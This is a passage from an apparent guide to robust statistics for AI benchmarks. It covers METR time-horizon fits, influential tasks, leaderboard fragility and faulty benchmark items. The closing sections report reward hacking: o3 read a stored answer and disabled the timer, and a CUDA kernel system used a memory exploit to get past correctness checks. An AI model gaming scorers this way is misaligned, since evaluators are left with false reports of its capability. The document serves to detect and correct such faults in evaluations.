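Because runs tend to agree, the data also contain less information than the number of runs suggests. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reanalysed the 24,008 runs that METR has published for the current suite. In one of its worked examples, a correlation of just 0.1 between runs shifts the estimate of a parameter from its true value of 0.5 to 0.37. For the time horizon, the effective sample size is closer to the number of task families than to the number of runs.

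### How successes on easy tasks lower the horizon

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every run of every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered record was strictly better than the real one, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

The two horizons determine the slope, which was about 0.6 for the real data and about 0.9 for the altered data. The table shows the success rates that the two curves imply, calculated from the published horizons.

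| Task length | Real data | Altered data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 96% |
| 2 hours | 74% | 80% |
| 5 hours | 63% | 63% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 25% |

The curves cross at about five hours. Removing the failures on easy tasks makes the curve steeper, which raises it for tasks shorter than five hours and lowers it for longer ones. The 80% horizon is below five hours and the 50% horizon is above, so the 80% horizon gets longer and the 50% horizon gets shorter.

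A few such failures can have this effect because short tasks are high-leverage points. Each task pulls on the slope by w(S − p) log(h/t). With equal weights and the curve for the real data, the pull is −6.4 for a one-minute task that the model fails on every run, and −0.7 for a four-hour task that it fails on every run. Failing the one-minute task therefore counts about nine times as much, although it is almost no evidence about whether the model can do a day's work.

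METR found a substantial drop only for Opus 4.6, whose horizon was the closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks. Weaker models fail many of the longer tasks, and those failures constrain the right-hand side of the fitted curve. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so little data constrains that side of the curve for Opus 4.6.

A mistake in METR's software had a similar effect. Until March 2026, the fitting procedure included a penalty on β², which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones. METR (2026) noted in January that better results on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because a curve with only two parameters can't fit easy and hard tasks separately.

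Failures on a few long tasks can distort the curve in the other direction. The December 2025 post *How to game the METR plot* reports that an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate of 0% on tasks of two to four hours, a range with only six samples, most of them from cybersecurity contests. The zeros pulled the curve below the 95% confidence intervals for its success rates on tasks of 30 minutes to an hour and of one to two hours. The post suggests that Anthropic may have limited the model's hacking skills for safety reasons. If so, the zeros would be correct scores on those tasks but a poor guide to how the model handles other long tasks.

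### Curves that are less sensitive to outliers

METR tried about a dozen alternative fits. Several of them limit the influence of surprising failures, much as a robust average limits extreme scores:

- The reliability ceiling multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so the curve always allows at least a 0.5% chance of failing a trivial task.
- The Cauchy curve replaces the logistic function by 1/2 + arctan(x)/π, which approaches 100% much more slowly. At x = 10 it leaves a 3% chance of failure, compared with 0.005% for the logistic curve.
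- Squared-error fits minimise the weighted squared difference between S and p instead of maximising the likelihood.
- The beta-binomial fit assumes that all runs on a task share one success probability, which can differ somewhat from the curve. Eight failures on one task then count for less than eight independent failures.
- The fixed slope gives all AI models the same β, so failures by one model on easy tasks can barely change its slope.

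The squared-error fit multiplies each task's pull on the slope by a factor proportional to p(1 − p), which is close to zero where the curve predicts near-certain success. In the example above, the failed one-minute task's pull is then about three-quarters that of the failed four-hour task, instead of nine times as large.

METR also tried a Weibull survival curve and several methods that assume no particular formula, such as local regression (LOESS), monotone splines and rolling averages. Across the reasonable methods, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizon, by up to 35%, and many raised the 80% horizon, by up to 100%. Other models' results usually changed less. This variation is small compared with the bootstrap interval, whose upper end is more than twelve times its lower end.

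METR compared the fits by leaving out one family at a time, fitting each curve to the remaining tasks and predicting the results for the missing family. The fixed slope predicted best by both squared error and likelihood. LOESS, the Weibull curve, the reliability ceiling and the original logistic curve performed similarly to one another and were not far behind. METR did not include the Cauchy or squared-error fits in that group, so greater resistance to outliers did not by itself improve predictions.

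The success of the fixed slope suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. With a fixed slope, the other models' results help determine the slope for Opus 4.6, which statisticians call borrowing strength. But the test is only indirect evidence about the horizon. Only about one task in seven lasts eight hours or more, so a curve can predict most of the suite well and still be wrong about where success falls to 50%.

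### The RE-Bench tasks

METR keeps most of its tasks private so that developers can't train on them, but 34 are public. When METR left these out, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

METR traced almost all of the drop to RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research engineering tasks. The suite includes five of these tasks, all public. Opus 4.5, the preceding model, already had a perfect score on one. The table shows the success rates on the other four.

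| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| nanogpt_chat_rl | 0% | 100% |
| rust_codecontests_inference | 25% | 100% |
| small_scaling_law | 25% | 86% |
| fix_embedding | 50% | 100% |

The labels in METR's data suggest that each of these four tasks is its own family. If so, the total number of copies of them in a bootstrap resample follows a binomial distribution with 80 draws and a probability of 5%. The average is four copies, but 9% of resamples contain at most one and 5% contain eight or more. The bootstrap interval therefore already reflects much of the dependence on RE-Bench, and it easily includes the private-only estimate of 7 hours 11 minutes.

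Fits that handle failures on easy tasks better still have this dependence. For several of them, METR published horizons corrected for errors in task length and the percentage change from the correction. Undoing the correction gives the approximate horizons below.

| Fit | All tasks | Private tasks only | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12.0 hours | 7.2 hours | −40% |
| Reliability ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.0 hours | −38% |
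| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 7.5 hours | −33% |
| Fixed slope | 8.4 hours | 5.8 hours | −31% |

Even with a fixed slope, the horizon falls by almost a third. These methods limit how far a surprising failure on an easy task can tilt the curve. They can't do much about the influence of the RE-Bench tasks, which is large because few other tasks test Opus 4.6 at the limit of its ability.

A method that limited the influence of those tasks might do more harm than good. Trimming the most influential tasks, for example, would have lowered the horizon by removing some of the best evidence of progress. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 also does particularly well on other tasks that involve optimising a program or a model. The high scores therefore look like a real improvement,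 although a few tasks of one type may exaggerate how far it extends to other long tasks.

The same technique therefore has different merits for short and long tasks. Failures on one-minute tasks are influential because of the shape of the curve, and limiting their effect on a 12-hour horizon loses little information about long tasks, though these failures would still matter to someone who needs a model that never fails at simple work. The RE-Bench results are influential because there are few of them. The next section describes formal ways to find influential tasks by measuring how the result changes when they are dropped.

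### Errors in the task lengths

The fit treats every task's length as exact, but a wrong length can distort the curve as much as a wrong score. By comparing repeated measurements, METR estimated that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. The longest listed times are especially likely to be overestimates, because an upward error can place a task among the longest. These overestimates raise the 50% horizon of the strongest models.

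METR tried a simple remedy, capping all task lengths at eight hours. This Winsorizes the upper end of the lengths instead of the scores. The cap lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. Some horizons still exceeded eight hours, which suggests that they were not due to extremely overestimated lengths for a few long tasks.

A second method, SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), estimates the effect of the errors by making them worse:

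1. Add random errors of a known size to the task lengths.
2. Fit the curve again, and repeat for 200 data sets at each size of error.
3. Estimate how the horizon changes as the errors grow.
4. Extend that relationship backwards to the case of no error.

SIMEX lowered the logistic curve's 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. After the same correction, the Weibull, reliability-ceiling and fixed-slope curves gave horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, so the methods agreed much more closely than before. However, all of these figures depend on extrapolation. When METR added as much error as it believes the data already contain, the effect on the horizon ranged from nothing to an increase of 150%. METR could not rule out any true reduction from 0% to 60%.

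Another source of error works in the opposite direction, because METR averages only the times of people who completed a task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times also made the confidence intervals 14% wider, but this covers only random error. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and redrawing tasks can't reveal it because it affects all of them.

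### A curve with task difficulties

METR's logistic curve assumes that difficulty increases linearly with the logarithm of human time. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a monotone spline, a flexible curve that can flatten or steepen but never turn downwards. They used the same spline for all 26 AI models in their data, which covered 228 tasks.

Their fuller version also gives each task its own difficulty θ. The log-odds that model j succeeds on a task are

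αⱼ − βθ,

where αⱼ is the model's ability and β is the same for all models. The difficulties vary around the value that the spline gives for the task's length, with part of the variation shared by tasks in the same family. This offers another way to deal with outliers. If most models fail a two-minute task, the fit can treat it as an unusually hard two-minute task instead of bending every model's curve to accommodate the failures. The fit also allows for correlation between runs, so a task with many runs has less influence than it would if they were independent.

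The spline is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in the suite is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the fits on held-out families, using four measures of accuracy and three ways of weighting the tasks. One measure assesses only the horizon. For the 50% horizon, it counts failures on tasks shorter than the estimate and successes on longer tasks. A failure on a one-second task counts no more than a failure just below the horizon, so the measure is resistant to outliers. Both spline models beat a logistic curve with a shared slope on all twelve combinations of measure and weighting. The shared slope beat METR's separate slopes on eleven, which supports METR's finding about the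 fixed slope.

Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals, although METR had found that reasonable changes to the analysis generally kept horizons inside them. This can happen because the bootstrap resamples the tasks but fits the same kind of curve each time, so the intervals don't account for the curve having the wrong shape.

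For the strongest models, the logistic curve and both spline models nearly coincide, so a more realistic curve does little to settle how long Opus 4.6's horizon is. Nguyen and Fithian add that the relationship between human time and difficulty could flatten or steepen again beyond the longest current tasks, and the existing data could not show this.

### Doubling times and longer tasks

Many readers care less about one model's horizon than about how quickly horizons grow, and that rate is less sensitive to errors in task length. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, although the horizons themselves changed much more. This is because multiplying every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend up or down on a logarithmic scale but doesn't change its slope.

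The estimated doubling time changes if the error in the listed task lengths depends on how long the task is. Suppose measured horizons grow from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, which is one doubling every four months. If the longest tasks really take twice their listed times and the short ones are listed correctly, the real growth is from 1 hour to 32 hours, or one doubling every 3.2 months. This could happen if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test with the public data.

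Even a stable estimate of past growth may not forecast future growth reliably. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four models of progress that matched the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Moss also argues that METR overstates 80% horizons by about a factor of ten, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. METR's alternative curves mostly raised the 80% horizons, so even the direction of the error is disputed.

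More long tasks would help estimate the 50% horizon in a way that fitting a different curve can't. METR reported that the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times when it replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with the current 228. The need for such tasks is growing. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. No task in the current suite is longer than 30 hours, so the horizon of a model stronger than Opus 4.6 would depend on even fewer failures.

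## Counting how few items would change a conclusion

METR tested how its time horizons changed without the public tasks. An evaluator can also search for the smallest set of results that would reverse a finding if removed or changed. The size of that set complements a confidence interval by showing how much the finding depends on a few results in the sample.

### A lead of three items

Suppose two models answer the same 200 questions, and model A gets 150 right while model B gets 147. A leads by three questions, or 1.5 percentage points. Removing three questions that only A answered correctly produces a tie, and removing four puts B ahead. A corrected answer key could put B ahead by changing only two questions, if A had been the only one marked right on both and B became the only one marked right. B would then lead 149 to 148.

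The standard error of A's lead grows as the models disagree on more questions, but the count stays at three. If A alone solved three questions and B alone solved none, the standard error is 0.9 points. If A alone solved 23 and B alone solved 20, it is 3.3 points.

When scores have no upper limit, one result may be enough to change the conclusion. For example, the speed-up of 21 accounts for the coding agent's entire average gain.

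### Finding the most influential results

For a plain average, the evaluator finds the smallest set that changes the conclusion by removing scores in order of size. Finding it is harder for fitted models, because the effect of removing one result depends on which others remain. Trying every set quickly becomes impractical. With 400 data points there are about a billion ways to remove four, and checking them all at one second per analysis would take over 33 years.

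Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, replaced this search with an approximation, the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation (AMIP):

1. Give every data point a weight, which is 1 if the analysis includes the point and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Compute each point's influence score ψ, the rate at which the result changes as that point's weight changes while all the other weights stay at 1.
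3. Predict the effect of dropping a set of points by subtracting the sum of their influence scores from the result.
4. Sort the scores and drop the points that push the result furthest towards a reversal, up to a chosen share α of the data.
5. Repeat the original analysis without those points and check whether the conclusion changes.

Step 5 uses no approximation, so any reversal it confirms is certain. The same steps can test whether a result changes sign, loses statistical significance or becomes significant in the opposite direction.

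In one example, Broderick and colleagues reanalysed a trial of small loans to about 16,500 Mexican households. The loans appeared to reduce business profits by $4.55 per fortnight, with a standard error of $5.88. Dropping one household changed the estimate to a gain of $0.40, an unsurprising change of sign for an estimate so close to zero. Dropping 15 households gave a statistically significant gain of $7.03, with a standard error of $2.55.

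The approximation in step 3 can be poor for extreme points. For a mean, the influence score is (x − x̄)/n, which predicts that removing the speed-up of 21 will lower the average by 0.95, while the true drop is 1.0. In a regression the error can be far larger, because the exact effect of removing one point is the predicted effect divided by 1 − h, where h is the point's leverage. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to tasks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 hours, the longest task has a leverage of 0.984, so removing it changes the slope by 62.5 times the predicted amount. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) notes that such approximations systematically underestimate the effects of both extreme points and sets of points.

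The search can also miss an influential set. If two 20-hour tasks have the same surprising result, removing one barely moves the line because the other still holds it in place, but removing both has a large effect. Statisticians call this masking, and *Approximations to Worst-Case Data Dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2025) showed that it can make AMIP fail in linear models. One remedy is to remove the most influential point, recompute all the scores and repeat. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) presents a search method that can handle millions of observations on a single processor thread. It also warns that someone could use such a method to steer a result by choosing which records to leave out.

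### Votes on model leaderboards

The best-known application to AI evaluation concerns leaderboards based on votes. On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The platform converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a score θᵢ and sets the probability that model i beats model j at

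P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

The fitted scores are the ones that make the observed votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side, and models are ranked by score. Each vote pulls on a model's score in proportion to the difference between the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted probability of a win. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a win pulls its score up with weight 0.05 and a loss pulls it down with weight 0.95, so one loss cancels nineteen wins.

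Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) adapted AMIP to this model in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. To test whether the set of top k models could change, they compared each model in the top k with each one outside it, starting with the closest pairs. They dropped the votes that most influenced the difference between the two scores, refitted the model and checked the new order. On a data set of about 50,000 votes, this took under three minutes on a personal computer.

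The table shows how many dropped votes were enough to change the leader. Smaller sets might also change it, since the search can miss them. The last column is for rankings based on confidence intervals.

| Platform | Judge | Votes | Dropped to change the leader | Share | Dropped to change the top group, using intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Human | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 29 |
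| Chatbot Arena | Model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% | 75 |
| Vision Arena | Human | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 125 |
| Webdev Arena | Human | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 160 |
| Search Arena | Human | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 25 |
| MT-bench | Model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% | 40 |
| MT-bench | Human | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 92 |

In historical Chatbot Arena data, the top two models were both versions of GPT-4. They swapped places when Huang and colleagues dropped two votes in which one of them had lost to Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, both ranked far lower. GPT-5.1, a newer model, judged that a typical user would have preferred the GPT-4 answer both times. The closest pairs further down the ranking were even more fragile, and dropping a single vote was enough to change which models made the top ten and the top twenty.

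Much of this fragility came from how close the leading models were. After Huang and colleagues removed every vote involving the second-placed model, they had to drop 38 more votes to change the leader. When they instead removed all votes involving the models in second to fifth place, they had to drop 63. Basketball rankings are similarly fragile, as dropping 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team.

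MT-bench was the only one of these AI evaluations in which changing the leader took more than 1% of the votes. It uses 80 carefully designed questions, and most of its human judges were graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that better questions and expert judges explain its stability. The evidence doesn't rule out other explanations, because MT-bench also compares only six models, and a wider gap between the top two would also make the leader harder to change. Changing the leader took 92 votes in MT-bench and 61 in Search Arena, so the difference is smaller in absolute terms than in percentages.

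Neither human nor model judges gave consistently more stable rankings. On Chatbot Arena, rankings from human votes were more fragile for most values of k, but rankings from the model's votes were more fragile for the top three. On MT-bench, rankings from the model's votes were more fragile for every k tested.

### Rankings based on confidence intervals

A natural response is that the top two models on Chatbot Arena were statistically tied, so their order already meant little. The platform also publishes a ranking in which several models can share first place, because a model's rank is 1 plus the number of models whose bootstrap intervals lie entirely above its own.

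In an appendix, Huang and colleagues repeated their test on these interval-based rankings, counting any change in the group that shares first place. On Chatbot Arena, the number of human votes they had to drop to change that group rose from 2 to 29, which is only 0.05% of the data. On Webdev Arena it rose from 18 to 160. On Search Arena it fell from 61 to 25, because another model can join the top group once its interval overlaps the leader's, without overtaking the leader. Interval-based ranks therefore avoid some false precision, but a few votes can still move a model across the threshold for sharing a rank.

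### Altering results instead of removing them

AMIP measures the effect of missing data. If the concern is that some results are wrong, the relevant count is how many would have to change. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, define two measures for n scores:

- The threshold breakdown point for a shift η is m/n, where m is the smallest number of altered scores that can move the estimate by at least η.
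- The m-sensitivity is the largest shift that altering m of the scores can cause.

The classical breakdown point, applied to bootstrap quantiles in an earlier section, is the special case in which η grows without limit. On a benchmark, a shift of only 1.5 points can change the conclusion.

For a mean of scores between 0 and 1, both measures follow from sorting the scores. The largest possible fall comes from changing the m highest scores to 0, and the largest possible rise from changing the m lowest to 1:

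largest fall = (sum of the m highest scores) / n,

largest rise = (m − sum of the m lowest scores) / n.

The m-sensitivity is the larger of the two. For pass/fail results, it is m/n if there are at least m passes or m failures to change.

Suppose 200 graded answers have a mean of 0.60 and the pass mark is 0.50. The total score has to fall by 20 to bring the mean down to the pass mark. If at least 20 answers have full marks, changing 20 of them to zero is enough. If the best answers score only 0.8, it takes 25 changes. An evaluator who removed answers instead would have to remove 40 with full marks, because removal also reduces the number of answers in the average.

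If scores are unbounded, the ordinary mean has a threshold breakdown point of 1/n for every η. Robust estimates do better. To find the most that changing m scores can raise Huber's estimate, we replace the m lowest scores with extremely high ones and recompute the estimate. With the spread σ held at its original value, changing any one of the twenty speed-ups moves Huber's estimate of 1.02 by at most 0.04.

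Ke and Avella Medina extend the measures to significance tests, where an altered result can change both the estimate and its standard error. In their example, a trial of calcium for blood pressure in 21 men found no significant effect at the 5% level, but altering one measurement could have made the effect significant. No single alteration could have made it significant at the 0.1% level.

### Uncertainty in the count itself

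A new sample would give a different threshold breakdown point and m-sensitivity, so Ke and Avella Medina also provide a bootstrap for these measures:

1. Draw a random weight for each score from a distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, such as the exponential distribution.
2. Recompute the robust estimate from the weighted scores.
3. Recompute the m-sensitivity or threshold breakdown point, treating m as a share m/n of the total weight, because the scores no longer count equally.
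4. Repeat many times and use the variation in the recomputed values to form an interval.

This multiplier bootstrap gives each score a continuously varying weight, whereas the ordinary bootstrap redraws scores with replacement, so each score appears a whole number of times. In simulations with 100 and 1,000 normally distributed scores, the multiplier bootstrap reproduced the true sampling variation well, with small errors in the tails with 100 scores.

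The proof requires independent scores, an estimate that limits the influence of outlying scores, and a score distribution that is smooth near the points where the worst-case alterations begin. It therefore covers Huber's estimate on continuous scores, but not an ordinary mean or pass/fail results. No published version seems to cover clustered evaluation data, though the obvious extension would be to give each cluster a single weight.

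An ordinary interval is enough for the lead of three questions. With a standard error of 3.3 points, the 95% interval for the lead is −4.9 to 7.9 points, or a net difference of −10 to 16 questions out of 200.

### Significant results that depend on few items

A small count is expected when a lead is not significant, but a significant lead can also depend on few items. Suppose A alone solves 40 of the 200 questions and B alone solves 20. A leads by 10 points, or 2.6 standard errors. Removing six of the 40 questions only A solved, or 3% of the test, makes the lead insignificant, and removing 21 of them reverses it.

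Broderick and colleagues explain the general pattern with a signal-to-noise ratio. Let Δ be the change that would reverse the sign of a result, and let σ be its standard error multiplied by √N, where N is the number of data points. The result is significant at the 5% level if

Δ/σ > 1.96/√N.

According to the AMIP approximation, dropping a share α of the data can reverse the sign if

Δ/σ ≤ T(α),

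where T(α) depends on the tail of the influence scores and is never more than √(α(1 − α)). The significance threshold shrinks towards zero as N grows, while T(α) settles at a positive value. If the influence scores are normally distributed, T(α) is about 0.027 for α = 1%. A ratio of 0.025 is then 2.5 standard errors from zero with 10,000 data points and 25 standard errors with a million, but dropping the most influential 1% reverses the sign in both cases. This can happen with a correct model and no outliers.

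To turn a lead in accuracy into a tie, an evaluator must remove a share of items equal to the lead. If A keeps its 1.5-point lead on a test of 20,000 questions, and the models disagree as often as in the 23-to-20 case, the lead is 4.6 standard errors. Removing 1.5% of the questions would still eliminate it, but that is 300 questions instead of three. A larger test therefore protects against ten wrongly scored questions, but not against an answer key that is wrong on 2% of questions, if the errors favour one model.

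Robust estimation does not necessarily solve this problem. In a study of cash payments to Mexican families, Broderick and colleagues found that trimming outliers did not necessarily make the results less sensitive to dropped data. A small difference between two models is still small after outliers are removed.

### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

The main objection to these counts is that nobody removes data in the most damaging way, and random removal is far less harmful. When Huang and colleagues dropped a random 1% of the votes, 100 times per data set, the leader on Chatbot Arena with human judges stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials, and the leader on every other data set never changed. A small worst-case count therefore doesn't mean that repeating the evaluation would probably change the conclusion.

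But real losses and errors are often not random. People who drop out of a study may differ from those who stay, and an automatic grader may reject one model's answer format while accepting another's. The population that matters may also differ from the one sampled. If dropping 0.1% of the data reverses a finding, a slightly different mix of users or tasks might reverse it too. On open voting platforms, someone may choose the votes deliberately. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding a few hundred rigged votes to 1.7 million significantly changed the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking. Broderick and colleagues recommend treating a result that fails their test as less likely to hold in somewhat different populations, but they do not recommend discarding it for failing.

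Konrad and Kuschnig answer the objection more formally by testing whether the most influential set has more influence than random sampling would produce. They exclude that set, divide the remaining data into blocks and find the largest influence in each. They then fit an extreme value distribution to these maxima and calculate the probability of an influence at least as large as the one observed. The right distribution is the Fréchet, which allows very large values, for sets of a fixed size in heavy-tailed data, and the Gumbel for light-tailed data or sets that grow slowly with the sample.

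The method applies to linear regression, so it doesn't cover Bradley-Terry scores or METR's curves. It also has difficulty with rare events. For the twenty speed-ups, it would have to compare the ratio of 21 with the nineteen ordinary programs, and would classify that ratio's influence as excessive even if one program in twenty really does become 21 times faster.

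## Finding out whether an influential item is a fault or a result

Konrad and Kuschnig's test would flag the speed-up of 21 whether the agent had found a better algorithm or the timer had failed. Suppose that the agent properly rewrites a slow program in one evaluation, returns an answer that an earlier run left in memory in another, and gets the same twenty ratios both times. Every statistic computed from those ratios would also be the same, so an evaluator would need other evidence to tell the two cases apart, such as the program's code, the log of the run or a new measurement on different inputs.

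### Causes, evidence and treatment

| Cause | Evidence that identifies it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | Experts who solve the item without seeing the key agree on a different answer | Correct the key and rescore every model |
| Broken question or test | The question has no single answer, or a valid solution fails the test | Repair the item, or remove it for every model |
| Infrastructure failure | The log shows a crash or lost connection that the model did not cause | Run it again |
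| Grader error | The response means the same as the key, but the grader marks it wrong | Fix the grader and rescore all responses |
| Exploited scorer | The code or transcript shows a high score without the work | Count the run as a failure and report how many there were |
| Leaked item | The model knows details of the solution that the task does not state | Exclude the item for every model, and also report the score with it |
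| Rare ability | The solution is sound, and the model solves new items of the same kind | Keep the item |
| Rare failure | The item is sound, and the model fails new items of the same kind | Keep the item and describe the failure |

Repeating a run shows whether its result was luck, but usually not whether the item is faulty. A good model will fail every time if the answer key is wrong, and an exploit may succeed every time. Testing on new items of the same kind gives better evidence because they are less likely to share the fault.

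Repeating runs can also bias the score. If an evaluator repeats every failed run once and keeps the second result, a model that succeeds half the time appears to succeed 75% of the time. Evaluators should therefore decide whether to repeat a run based on its log, not its score.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR handles such problems. METR makes six runs on each task, about 1,000 in all, and often has to restart some because the infrastructure broke or a task needed fixing. It also checks whether the model had a large enough token budget. Language models, keyword searches and staff then flag runs that may have exploited the scorer, and several people review the flagged runs before METR finalises the scores.

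A run that exploits the scorer is a fault if the evaluation measures coding skill, but a result if the evaluator wants to know how often a model cheats. This is why the recommendation in the table is to count such runs as well as fail them.

### How often surprising items are faulty

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) reports a check of questions from fifteen older benchmarks. The researchers gave the questions to several leading models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete, such as one from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, that mentions ten stalls at the start and twenty at the end. They removed 662 of 3,662 questions (18%), more than half of them from a single image benchmark. Without that benchmark,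 the share is 10%. On most of the benchmarks, wrong answer keys and bad questions explained over half of the models' apparent mistakes.

Such faults don't affect all models equally. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) note that DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on GSM8K before revision and the second-highest after it.

Truong and colleagues search for faults in the pattern of passes and failures across many models. If the total score captures everything a benchmark measures about a model, the probability that model i passes item j is

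P(i passes j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − zⱼ))),

where θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ the item's difficulty. Abler models are then more likely to pass every item, so any two items should be positively correlated across models. A wrong answer key breaks this pattern, because the strongest models give the right answer and lose the point.

Truong and colleagues ranked the items of nine benchmarks by their average correlation with the other items, and experts read the fifty most suspicious in each. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the fifty had a real flaw. On GSM8K, the method led an expert to sixteen faulty questions that Vendrow and colleagues had missed. The method needs results from many different models, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations.

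The method can also flag a sound item. If a benchmark mixes two skills, and models that are good at one tend to be bad at the other, items that test the less common skill may correlate negatively with the rest. Automatically deleting every flagged item would remove the evidence of that skill. Truong and colleagues use the correlations only to choose items for expert review.

Coding benchmarks have a different weakness, in that the hidden tests that decide whether a solution passes can reject correct ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the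 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a function with a particular name. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the task description left out. The 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark, even though three experts had already screened every task for such problems in 2024.

Unexpected successes exposed a second problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required an edit_only parameter that the task description did not explicitly specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that the web framework Django added this parameter around version 4.1, so the model was using knowledge of the later code.

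To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models about each task for up to fifteen turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Leaks and faulty tests compound each other, because a model that can reproduce the original fix may pass a faulty test that a model solving only the stated problem fails. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

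### Runs that exploit the scorer

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes runs in which models raised their scores by tampering with the scoring code or finding a stored answer. In one, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program found the correct answer in the scoring system's memory, returned it, and disabled the step that made the timer wait for the chip to finish, so the measured running time was close to zero.

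On RE-Bench, METR first checked the runs with unusually high scores. Where it found cheating, it read every run in the same group of tasks and found many more attempts, because much of the cheating had failed and so had not produced a high score. High scores could not reveal cheating on HCAST, a larger set of software tasks, because scores there cannot exceed 1 and a successful cheat looks like any other pass. METR instead had another model read the transcripts and flag suspicious ones for human review. It found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, compared with about 30% on RE-Bench.

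METR compared its two methods on a set of RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). The monitoring model found four cases of cheating and the search for high scores found three, with two in common, so METR knew of five cases. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of an animal population, and the same calculation suggests a total of about 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 cases. It assumes that the methods miss cases independently. If both tend to miss subtle cheating, the true total is higher. METR warned that its counts might be significant underestimates.

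Exploits can also produce very large speed-ups. In early 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels (small programs for graphics chips). The company reported speed-ups of up to 381 times on individual operations and a median of 1.34 times across 250 tasks. Outside analysts failed to verify them. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

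The tasks came from KernelBench, which compares a kernel's output with a reference program's output. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) explains that KernelBench ran the reference program first, so a new kernel could retrieve the finished result instead of computing it. The benchmark also marked at least one kernel correct even though its parallel threads could interfere with each other.

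In a later study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), Sakana AI measured how much such loopholes matter. Its new system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks. Excluding the tasks with loopholes reduced the average to 1.49 times, so the apparent gain over the original programs shrank by 77%. Some kernels had false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. A median or trimmed mean would have limited the effect of those kernels on the score, but it would have kept smaller false speed-ups and made the loopholes harder to notice.

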